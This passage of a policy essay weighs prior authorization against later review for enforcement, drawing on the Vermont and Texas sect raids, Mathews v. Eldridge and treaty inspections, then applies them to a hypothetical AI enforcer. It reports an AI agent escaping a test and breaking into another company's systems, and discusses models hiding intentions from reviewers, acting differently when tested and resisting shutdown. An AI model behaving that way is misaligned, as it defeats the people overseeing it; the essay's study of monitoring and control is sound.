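Vermont had a better argument for treating church membership as evidence than Mahady allowed. He compared Island Pond with Burlington and Middlebury, where some parents also beat their children, but nobody in Burlington taught every parent to do it. A former member told a reporter that the church's leader and his wife sent instructions on disciplining children, including a method of striking a naked child over the whole body. If all the parents followed those instructions, church membership was evidence about each of their children. The state could not show that they did, and witnesses in the Texas case conceded that families in that sect differed. One of Vermont's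 lawyers nevertheless told Mahady that the danger to each child was the church's teachings, which he compared to bacteria. That argument would let an enforcer remove children from any community whose beliefs it considered harmful, which a pluralist framework is meant to prevent.

Another weakness of evidence about a closed community is that it comes mostly from people who have left. One of the worst accounts in Kent concerns a seven-year-old girl who came back from Spain with scars after living with church members there. By the time of the raid, she had been with her mother in Alabama for over a year. Her scars showed what some members were capable of, but the state needed evidence about children still inside, and the church was the only source of that.

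### The children who went back

The strongest case for the Vermont raid is that if the state must name a child before it can act, a community can put its children out of reach by refusing to name them. The church registered few births, ran its own graveyard and, according to Burchard, was organized to hide which parents and children were involved. He thought this left his department no choice. Mahady would have answered that the state cannot treat a parent's refusal to talk to the police as proof that the parent has beaten a child.

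Perhaps the best evidence for the state came from Mahady's own earlier findings. In a 1983 custody case between a father who had left the church and a mother who had stayed, he found that adults in the community had beaten their children frequently and methodically, in whippings that lasted hours. In a passage quoted in Project NoSpank's *Have We Lost the Children?*, he added that the abuse would probably resume if they went back. His later decision to send 112 other children home has puzzled critics, but the two decisions are consistent because in the custody case he had testimony about particular children. The custody case also shows that a court could protect a child from this community when somebody brought it evidence about that child.

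That is little comfort to a child whose parents both stayed. Rebecca Gonyaw was two at the time of the raid and left the church at about fifteen. She told Bazilchuk that all sorts of adults had hit her, and that people had beaten her on the soles of her feet. Other children of the raid, by then adults, said at a church gathering that their parents had disciplined them out of love. One of them, Jessica Wall, cried as she remembered the police arriving when she was seven. The gathering celebrated Mahady's ruling, so it would not have attracted many people like Gonyaw.

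Nobody knows how many of the 112 suffered further beatings. The Cult Education Institute's *Vermont village accepts church once under fire*, an undated news report, says that the state had received no reports of abuse by members since the raid, and that no earlier complaint was proved in court. Because the community reported hardly anything, the lack of reports is weak evidence that abuse had stopped. One earlier complaint, the assault charge over the seven-hour whipping, failed because the case took too long to come to trial.

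The raid may also have made the state reluctant to try again. Burchard lost his job, and the attorney general's political career collapsed. Chris Braithwaite, the editor of the Barton Chronicle, had given the state an affidavit supporting an investigation. He told Bazilchuk that officials had learned to leave such groups alone to protect their careers. William Young, who then ran the child-protection agency, denied that it had backed away. If Braithwaite was right, a strong later review prevented wrongful interventions partly by making officials reluctant to intervene at all, so they also missed violations. Similarly, FBI analysts may have given up some justified searches along with the careless ones.

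In Texas, the police would not have entered the ranch that April without Swinton's hoax calls, and the men who were assaulting girls there might have continued for years. A reviewer who exposed the hoax in time would have prevented a wrongful entry but left the girls at the ranch. The sheriff had another source, a former member who had given him accurate information more than twenty times over four years. On 5 April this informer told him that men in the sect often married girls under sixteen. It is unclear from the application whether the sheriff had heard this before the raid. If he had, he could perhaps have sought a warrant on true evidence.

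Later review could return the children, but it could not undo everything. The Vermont children lost a day. Those in Texas spent about two months in the care of strangers, and the state spent at least $12 million, according to CESNUR. After the Texas custody rulings, the police still knew what the girls had told them. That was fortunate for the girls whose abusers went to prison, but a community that had done nothing wrong would also have had its bedrooms searched and its children questioned, and no court could have reversed that.

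Germany dealt with the same church more successfully. On 5 September 2013, police took children from Twelve Tribes communities in Bavaria after a reporter had secretly filmed adults caning them. German law forbids parents to hit children at all, so the courts did not have to decide how much hitting was too much. A family court had approved the removal in advance, and German courts then examined each child's situation separately. That was part of the reason the European Court of Human Rights upheld their decisions to restrict the parents' custody in 2018.

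## What changes when the enforcer is an AI?

In Vermont, Judge Mahady handled about forty children's cases in a day. An AI enforcer could send a judge forty requests before he had finished reading one. Thousands of copies might work at the same time, and none would have a salary or a reputation to lose. The usual arguments for warrants and for damages are based on human officers, so some of those arguments may not apply to an AI.

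The closest evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before a risky step, and researchers have begun to measure how well that works. These users are approving work they asked for, whereas an authorizing body would be protecting a community that never wanted the enforcer's attention. But both must judge a stream of requests from a machine that works much faster than they do.

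### Ten thousand requests a day

Suppose an AI enforcer asks for permission 10,000 times a day. That is less than half the number of searches that American police make on an average day, by Bar-Gill and Friedman's rough estimate of 8.6 million a year. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each request, about the median in the Utah study, the work takes 500 hours a day, or about 63 people working eight-hour days without a break. At thirty minutes each, it takes 5,000 hours and 625 people.

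A government could afford either number, but the workload depends on what needs permission. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. One person spending three minutes reading each action would need 110 working days. Reviewers could not approve every step taken by thousands of such agents, but they might be able to approve every entry into a community.

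### How people handle an AI's requests

Reviewers also have to stay alert. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve its commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them. People may review one plan more carefully than many separate commands, although users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

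Most commands are harmless, so the 97 percent approval rate does not prove that users are careless, any more than a high approval rate does for judges. To test how well users catch bad requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each request would reach the fiftieth in two and a half hours.

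The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts. A judge deciding whether the enforcer may enter a settlement would probably take more care. But Utah judges, who knew they were authorizing real searches, also approved more than 1,800 applications in under a minute each.

As users gain experience, they give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the figure was over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so some had apparently stopped approving actions in advance and instead watched and stepped in when needed. That suits a programmer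 who can stop an agent and undo most of its work, but it would do less for a settlement whose members the enforcer had already questioned.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or time pressure, so the change may not reflect growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and in 31 the prompt had displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

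### Threats faster than a reader

Adding human reviewers does not help when a threat moves faster than people can read. If the elders of the closed settlement start deleting the gate logs, the logs may be gone in seconds. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, the person responsible for an AI agent cannot supervise each act at machine speed. In such cases, prior authorization is possible only if an independent body has approved rules in advance or another AI reviews the request.

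Rules written in advance help only if they settle the case at hand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only the actions that an AI reviewer passed on to them. A third group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

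The people who wrote standing rules blocked about 40 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 54 percent in the group helped by the AI reviewer and 60 percent in the group that decided everything. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved two thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Writing rules may have made them less careful. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment.

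If a threat unfolds in seconds, requiring the enforcer to ask first amounts to forbidding it to act, because the answer comes too late. The body that approves the enforcer's rules therefore has to decide in advance whether it may act. One rule might let the enforcer copy, without reading, any record that somebody starts to delete while a request to inspect it is pending. A human reviewer could then take an hour to decide whether the enforcer may open the copy. This works for records because a sealed copy does the settlement little harm if the suspicion is wrong, but taking away a child has no such harmless first step.

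### An AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer can answer in seconds and does not tire. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent) and did equally well late in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer at OpenAI. In its example, the company's coding agent took 10,000 actions, 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it needs no permission. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. If a person needs three minutes for each request, the reviewer cut that person's work from 36 hours to nine minutes.

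OpenAI's reviewer refused 90 percent of planted requests in which an agent went too far, even though it approves about 99 percent of the requests it reviews, a rate that would look like rubber-stamping in a court. Claude Code's users had nearly the same approval rate but, in a different test, caught less than 14 percent of such requests.

Justice Jackson's argument for a neutral outsider still applies when the enforcer is an AI rather than a police officer. Trębacz and colleagues keep acting and approving separate because OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. An AI enforcer trained to stop breaches could be as overeager as Jackson's detective.

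AI reviewers make mistakes too. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer also blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, or about 40 in every 10,000.

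The same reviewer works in two stages, which could also make better use of people. A quick check flags anything doubtful, including 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and a slower check reconsiders whatever was flagged. If people did the slower check, they would review about 850 of the 10,000 requests. At thirty minutes each, that would take 425 hours, or about 53 people, fewer than it would take to skim all 10,000 for three minutes each. But nobody would see the roughly 7 percent of the 52 dangerous requests that the quick check missed.

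### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

The officer and the magistrate in the earlier example each let through one baseless search in five. Because their errors were independent, only 4 percent of baseless searches went ahead. If they had always made the same errors, 20 percent would have, as though there were no magistrate. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to an AI that reviews code written by a model of the same family, and argues that the reviewer needs an outside specification to check the code against. The written limits of a pluralist framework could serve as such a specification, though they would not help with mistakes about the facts.

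AI models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different companies to judge which of two answers was better. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

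*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With *n* = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the result is 1.4, so the three judges together provide little more information than one. In the warrant example, a correlation of 0.56 would let about 13 percent of baseless searches go ahead (0.2² + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8).

It is unclear how to find a reviewer that makes different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as alike as models from one company. Adding five smaller, less accurate models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was right slightly less often than that of the original three.

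Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 programs and documents that one AI model had written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another company found 56.7 percent. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

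People might catch what an AI reviewer misses, because their mistakes have more varied causes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by three older AI models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Using both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Attentive reviewers with more time might do better.

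None of these tests covers an enforcer that sets out to deceive. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model can write a harmless-looking request or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not look. Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* mentions a variation in which an American and a Chinese watchman oversee each other. Each side's engineers would have a strong reason to look for deceit in the other's system, but Neyman does not say who would settle disagreements.

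### Correction in place of deterrence

Damages, discipline and the exclusion of evidence can make police careful because officers have savings, careers and convictions to lose. DeBardeleben points out that an AI system has no professional standing to protect and that prison cannot deter it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom. *Superintelligence and Law* lists possible penalties, such as disabling an agent, barring it from certain activities or modifying it, but questions whether the threat would deter it.

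*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful. Agents behave in ways that tend to bring about their goals, so a penalty that blocked those goals could influence an agent even if it felt no fear. Such a penalty might work on an enforcer that planned for its own future. But DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might conceal defects or resist shutdown, which would be dangerous in an enforcer that can overpower any community.

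The prospect of later review can still influence the people who build and run the enforcer. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) think this would not be enough for governments, because immunity protects officials from many lawsuits. They add that human subordinates may refuse an illegal order for fear of prosecution, while an AI trained only to be loyal might carry it out. They would therefore require AI agents with the government's most coercive powers to refuse unlawful acts, and would make the government prove that they will before using them.

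Later review of an AI enforcer would have to work mainly by correction. If reviewers discover that the enforcer treats identity papers in a safe as proof that the elders are holding people, they can order its operators to retrain it, give it a new rule, or take away its power to enter communities until the fault is gone. Officials in Vermont and analysts at the FBI may have reacted to criticism by holding back even where they had good grounds to act. An AI's operators could instead correct the specific mistake and replace every copy on the same day.

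Retraining can go wrong, however. *Deviant Machines* (2026) warns that penalties in training may teach a model evasion, so reviewers would need to test the corrected enforcer on new cases before its operators released it. *Superintelligence and Law* raises the possibility that people will be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, so the enforcer's makers would also have to build it to accept corrections ordered by the review body.

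### One flaw in every copy

Identical copies of an AI are easy to correct, but they repeat every unnoticed mistake. One FBI analyst's misunderstanding more than tripled the error rate in a six-month sample of searches. If every analyst had been a copy of that one, they would all have made the same mistake.

Suppose the copies of an enforcer carry out 10,000 interventions a day, and a flaw makes one in every 1,000 wrongful. Reviewers examine 300 interventions a day, chosen at random, for thirty minutes each, which takes about 19 people. The chance that a day's sample includes at least one wrongful intervention is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26 percent. After ten days it is 95 percent, by which time the flaw has caused about 100 wrongful interventions. If the reviewers recognize the mistake when they see it, one correction can stop the flaw from causing any more. Human officers go wrong for different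 reasons, so the same discovery in a human force might correct only one officer. *Deviant Machines* notes that some models act differently when they detect a test, which weakens inspection by sample.

Forethought has a similar worry about its nightwatchmen. If they were all identical and had a bug, every colony would be at the mercy of an AI with the same fault. Forethought suggests building them to very different designs that enforce the same policy, but acknowledges that more designs mean a higher chance that one of them is flawed. The trade-off is easy to see with invented numbers, if each design has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw and the flaws are independent:

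| | One design everywhere | Ten designs, each in a tenth of the communities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one design has a flaw | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that every community has a flawed enforcer | 1% | Practically zero |
| Average share of communities with a flawed enforcer | 1% | 1% |

Ten designs are safer against harm that stays within one community, since a flaw in one design then reaches only a tenth of the communities. But if a single breach could destroy everyone, one flawed design among the ten is enough to cause it, so using one thoroughly tested design is safer. Finding each flaw as quickly also takes about ten times as much inspection with ten designs. And if the designs shared errors as today's leading models do, the chance of a flaw in every community would be much higher than in the table.

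### Reasons, logs and who keeps them

Complete records make both prior authorization and later review easier. An AI enforcer can record its reasons in a secure, timestamped log before each intervention, which would achieve what Stuntz wanted from warrants, without needing a judge. An AI reviewer could quickly search everything the enforcer holds on the settlement and find the kind of omission that the judges in the Carter Page case could not see.

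Having to write reasons discourages police from making weak requests, but it would not discourage an AI that could draft 10,000 polished applications a day at almost no cost. The authorizing body could restore some of the pressure by limiting daily requests and lowering the limit when too many turned out to be baseless.

A polished application may also persuade a reviewer who should refuse it. According to Anthropic, its automated check receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The check did worse in tests when it received more than this. Magistrates, by contrast, usually have little except the officer's account.

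Another difficulty is that a series of harmless-looking requests can add up to something forbidden. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and nothing in the request reveals that the agent built the file from the raw invoices. An enforcer might similarly ask for the settlement's gate logs, then its clinic's appointments, then its school register, and end up with a detailed picture of every family. In the experiment, 80 volunteers each decided on twelve requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

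| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log in order of time | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

Only 20 people used each display, so the difference between the last two could be due to chance. The volunteers with the best display approved 86 percent of the safe requests, compared with 92 percent for those with the short description. They also still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, which suggests that better records help hurried reviewers but do not make them reliable.

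The researchers designed their system around a separate monitor that records what the agent does without relying on the agent's own account. An AI enforcer would need the same separation. DeBardeleben argues that whatever proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. Control of the log matters just as much. In Dharmapala and Miceli's model, a warrant rule restrains dishonest police because they must find real grounds before they can plant evidence. An enforcer that could write false log entries could always invent those grounds. It might also be able to break into the computer that holds the log, so the settlement should keep its own records. If the enforcer's log shows nobody leaving in March and the settlement's gate camera shows thirty people on their way to town, a reviewer will know that one record is false.

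## Which interventions should need permission first?

The right check on an AI enforcer may depend on the action it would take. American courts and economists have long dealt with similar choices, such as whether officials must hear a person before cutting off a benefit or may correct a mistake later. Their answers depend mostly on how often the first decision is wrong, whether the damage can be repaired, and how much harm waiting causes.

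### A hearing before the payments stop

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency asked him about his health, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and then told him by letter that he was no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons and invited him to reply. He answered that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability, but the payments stopped that summer. He could have asked for reconsideration and then a full hearing, with back pay if he won. Instead he sued, arguing that the agency had to hold the hearing before stopping his payments.

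The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. The Court weighed three factors: the importance of what the person stood to lose; the risk that the existing procedure would get the decision wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk; and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

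Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because a person cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while waiting for a ruling. Disability benefits do not depend on need, so the Court expected most recipients to have other means of support. It also thought a hearing would add less in disability cases, which usually depend on medical reports, than in welfare cases, which often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth.

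Both points were debatable. A person who lost disability benefits waited more than a year for a decision after a hearing. Of all decisions to stop benefits, 3.3 percent were later reversed, but the rate was 58.6 percent if one counted only certain appeals. The Court gave these figures little weight because people could submit new evidence when they appealed. Eldridge's family lost their furniture and their home after the payments stopped, as Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent, and back pay would not have returned the home.

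Earlier in the opinion, the Court observed that a claim to a prior hearing rests on the idea that a later one cannot give full relief. That reasoning applies well to the closed settlement, where the enforcer can return the gate logs but not the weeks a child has spent with strangers. The dispute over whether the elders are holding people is also more like *Goldberg* than *Mathews*, because it depends on whether to believe the woman who left or the men at the gate.

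Eldridge knew what the agency intended and could answer in writing before it acted, but no independent judge decided until later. A search warrant requires an independent magistrate's approval first, but the target isn't told beforehand. An enforcer's reviewers could provide both a chance to answer and an independent decision before it acts, unless a warning would help the elders hide evidence or people.

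*Adaptable Due Process* argues that officials should redo the *Mathews* balance as conditions change. A 1996 law gave American welfare agencies new reasons to cut their rolls and move more recipients into jobs, yet many of the safeguards stayed the same. The balance for an AI enforcer would also shift if a reliable AI reviewer could answer in seconds, since asking permission would then cause much less delay.

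### Safety rules and lawsuits

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors in choosing between regulating dangerous activities beforehand and making people pay for accidents afterwards: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and how much each approach costs to administer.

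His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, published in a journal in 1984, puts most of this into mathematics. Someone who spends *x* on care causes an accident with probability *p*(*x*), and the accident does harm *h*. Society wants the lowest possible value of *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But if victims sue only with probability *q*, and the person has assets of only *y*, a self-interested person minimizes

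*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Suppose someone with assets of 40 could cause harm of 100, and only half of victims sue. That person will take only as much care as if the harm were 20.

A regulator who sets a safety standard avoids this problem but does not know how dangerous each person is. The best single standard fits the average, so it demands too much of safe people and too little of dangerous ones. In Shavell's model, the best policy is often to combine lawsuits with a standard somewhat lower than regulators would set without them, because the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous people take extra care. A standard alone is just as good if lawsuits are very unlikely or injurers' assets are very small, and lawsuits alone are best if every victim sues and every injurer can pay in full.

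The enforcer would usually know more than its reviewers, who see only what it gives them, and this favours letting it act without permission. But someone who doesn't know that it has read their letters will not complain. Money cannot repair every harm, and the enforcer may not care about paying, though its operators might. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, notes that a liability system has costs only when harm occurs, whereas regulators generally have to work more often. But those costs are high, estimated at a dollar or more for every dollar that a victim receives.

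### When there is no time to ask

Police in the United States may enter a home without a warrant if waiting would be dangerous or pointless. In criminal investigations, the "exigent circumstances" exception lets police with probable cause enter at once if, for example, they are chasing a suspect or someone is about to destroy evidence. A separate exception covers entering to help someone in need. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds Warrantless Entry in Emergency Aid Case* gives the example of firemen, who should not need a warrant to enter a burning building.

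In January 2026 the Supreme Court decided how sure police must be that someone needs help before they enter a home without a warrant. William Case's girlfriend had called 911 to report that he was threatening to kill himself. Officers entered his Montana house without a warrant, and one of them shot and wounded him. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS applies emergency aid exception to warrant requirement* (2026), the justices unanimously upheld the entry because it was objectively reasonable, and refused to require probable cause. They also rejected the Montana Supreme Court's lower standard. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that officers in an emergency may search only as far as they need to help and stay safe, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court sides with Montana police on warrant requirements during emergencies* (2026).

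In *Court finds police properly entered man's home despite absence of a warrant*, Howe (2026) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch traced the emergency exception to an old rule that lets private citizens enter a neighbour's property to prevent serious physical harm. If any neighbour may break down a door to save a life, it is hard to argue that an AI enforcer should have to wait for permission. But an emergency makes waiting more dangerous without making entry any safer, and the officers in Montana shot the man they had come to help.

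The enforcer could also cause the emergency. In *Kentucky v. King* (2011), police banged on an apartment door, heard what sounded like people destroying drugs, and broke in. The Supreme Court held that police may rely on an emergency they prompted, as long as they did not violate or threaten to violate the Fourth Amendment. Under that rule, the enforcer could question the elders about the gate logs, see them start to delete the files, and enter the settlement without permission.

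According to congress.wiki's *50 U.S.C. 1805*, the US attorney general can authorize a wiretap before getting a court order. The attorney general must first reasonably determine that there is an emergency and that the facts would support an order. A judge must be told at the time, and the formal application must follow within seven days. If the judge refuses it, the wiretap must stop and the government generally cannot use what it learned unless there is a threat of death or serious injury. This gives the government a reason not to misuse the procedure, though it may have listened to someone's calls for a week before the refusal.

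### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose the enforcer proposes 1,000 interventions, of which 900 are justified and 100 are wrongful. Each wrongful intervention does 10 units of harm, and so does each real violation that goes unstopped.

Under prior authorization, the independent body stops half of the wrongful interventions, and the other 50 do harm of 500. It also mistakenly refuses 1 percent of the justified ones, and those nine refusals add 90. Waiting for an answer adds 0.2 for each of the 891 justified ones it approves, or about 178. The total is 768.

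Under later review, all 1,000 interventions go ahead. The reviewers identify half of the wrongful ones and undo 80 percent of the harm those did. The harm falls from 1,000 to 600, with no delays or refusals. In general,

prior authorization = *W* × *h* × (1 − *c*) + *J* × [(1 − *f*) × *d* + *f* × *m*]

later review = *W* × *h* × (1 − *s* × *u*)

where *W* and *J* are the numbers of wrongful and justified interventions, *h* is the harm of a wrongful one, *c* the share of wrongful requests the body stops, *f* the share of justified requests it refuses, *d* the cost of a delay, *m* the cost of a missed violation, *s* the share of wrongful interventions that reviewers find afterwards, and *u* the share of the harm they can undo in those cases.

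With both checks, later review applies to whatever the authorizing body lets through:

| | Prior authorization | Later review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body stops half; reviewers can undo 80% | 768 | 600 | 568 |
| Body stops half; reviewers can undo 10% | 768 | 950 | 743 |
| Body stops a tenth; reviewers can undo 80% | 1,168 | 600 | 808 |
| Body stops a tenth; reviewers can undo 10% | 1,168 | 950 | 1,123 |

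If reviewers can undo most of the harm, later review leads to smaller losses than prior authorization. If they can undo only a tenth of it, prior authorization is better, provided the authorizing body stops enough of the wrongful requests. A body that stops only a tenth of them is worse than no check, which would lead to a loss of 1,000.

Prior authorization is the better of the two single checks when

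*c* > *s* × *u* + *J* × [(1 − *f*) × *d* + *f* × *m*] / (*W* × *h*).

The last term is about 0.27 here, so the body must stop about 32 percent of wrongful requests if reviewers can undo 10 percent of the harm, and about 67 percent if they can undo 80 percent. The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, which would fall below both thresholds, while the automated check stopped 89 percent, which would exceed both.

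Using both checks is cheapest in the top two rows, as Shavell's model suggests, but the advantage in the first row is small. That advantage depends on the assumption that approval does not shield a wrongful intervention from later review, although American warrants often do. It would disappear if approval reduced the share of wrongful interventions that reviewers found from 50 to 42 percent.

The result is also sensitive to delay. A delay cost of 0.2 is what we would expect if waiting let 2 percent of real violations escape. If more than about 4 percent escaped, later review would beat prior authorization even in the second row, which is the reason for an emergency exception.

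A more accurate enforcer needs permission less, because requiring it would delay many justified interventions to stop a few wrongful ones. In the second row, prior authorization is not worthwhile if fewer than about 62 of the 1,000 interventions are wrongful. This makes a permanent rule hard to justify, because the enforcer's error rate might change with every update.

The formula does not by itself show that graver interventions need permission more. If wrongful interventions, missed violations and delays all became ten times as bad, every total would rise tenfold and the ranking would stay the same. Gravity favours permission only when the harm is also harder to undo, or when wrongful interventions become worse than missed violations and delays. Taking a child from its parents may meet the first condition, but it is less clear that it meets the second.

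The calculation treats the 1,000 proposals as fixed, although the enforcer and its operators would respond to the check. In the model in *The Economics of Search Warrants*, a stricter evidence standard makes police who do not much mind searching innocent people work harder to gather evidence by less invasive means before they request a warrant. An enforcer might likewise interview more former members before it asked to enter. Later review could also help the operators correct faults in the enforcer. If this reduced wrongful interventions from 100 to 80, later review's total in the second row would fall to 760, slightly below the total for prior authorization, unless the operators learned as much from refusals.

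A more basic objection concerns the number 10. The Cato Institute's *Economics Will Be Our Ruination II* discusses Orin Kerr's economic model of search law and warns that economics can look neutral while embedding values that people should discuss openly. The warning applies especially to a pluralist framework, whose communities disagree about what matters. One settlement might consider a stranger in the prayer hall a minor nuisance, while another might consider it a desecration that no apology could repair. The numbers would have to come from a process that the communities accept, not from the enforcer.

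### Votes to start and votes to stop

Some international treaties use forms of permission that fall between a warrant and a later review. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand an inspection at any site in another member state. The CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022), which reprints the 1996 treaty against nuclear explosions, also allows a member to request an inspection in another's territory. In both cases an executive council of member states can block the inspection, but the two councils have opposite voting rules:

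| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Inspection goes ahead | Unless three quarters of all members vote against it | Only if at least 30 members vote for it |
| If nobody votes | It goes ahead | It does not |

Eleven members who abstain or stay away can therefore guarantee a chemical weapons inspection, while 22 can prevent a nuclear one. The chemical weapons council may object only if a request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and does not decide whether the evidence is strong enough. After the inspection, it considers whether the requesting state abused its right to request one, and can consider whether that state should pay some of the cost.

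The different rules suit different kinds of evidence. People can move chemicals in hours but not the rubble left by an underground nuclear explosion, so the test ban treaty can give the accused state up to 72 hours to explain itself before the vote.

Neither rule has much of a record. The test ban treaty has never entered into force, so its council has never voted on an inspection. No state had used the chemical weapons procedure by April 2018, when the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the allies should have requested an inspection instead. An easy procedure is of little use if nobody invokes it, but an enforcer whose only job is to find violations would be unlikely to leave it unused.

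The test ban treaty also changes its voting rule as an inspection proceeds. The inspectors' first progress report is due within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. Drilling requires a majority vote in favour, so approval to begin an inspection does not cover everything the inspectors might later want to do. They must start with the least intrusive methods wherever possible.

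If a panel of reviewers had to vote to stop an entry into the closed settlement, the enforcer would tell them its plan and go ahead after twelve hours unless they objected. The panel could concentrate on doubtful cases and would never cause a long delay. But a reviewer who didn't read the file would in effect approve the entry, which is a worse form of the weakness seen in the hurried Utah judges. If the panel had to vote in favour, the enforcer could not enter when the reviewers hadn't read the file.

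### Inspecting records

The enforcer could inspect simple records, such as gate logs, under rules approved for a whole class of communities, with reviewers checking individual inspections later. If the woman's story turns out to be false, the enforcer can delete its copies, and the settlement has lost little. This resembles the first row of the table, where later review works better than prior authorization. Letters and medical notes belong in the second row, because nobody can make the enforcer's operators forget what they have read. The enforcer should need permission each time it inspects them. It would seldom have a good excuse to read them without permission, since it could make a sealed copy of any file the elders began to delete.

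Under this arrangement, later review may miss wrongful inspections because the settlement won't complain about an inspection it doesn't know about. If reviewers found only a tenth of the wrongful inspections, and could undo 80 percent of the harm from those, the total harm under later review would be 920, compared with 768 under prior authorization. The enforcer would therefore have to tell the settlement about each inspection, perhaps after a delay if telling it immediately would help the elders hide something.

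Simple records are also hard to separate from private ones because harmless requests can together reveal something private, so the reviewers would need to judge requests for several kinds of records together. Kerr's objection to advance conditions on computer searches does not apply to a decision on whether the enforcer may read the letters at all.

### Entering the settlement

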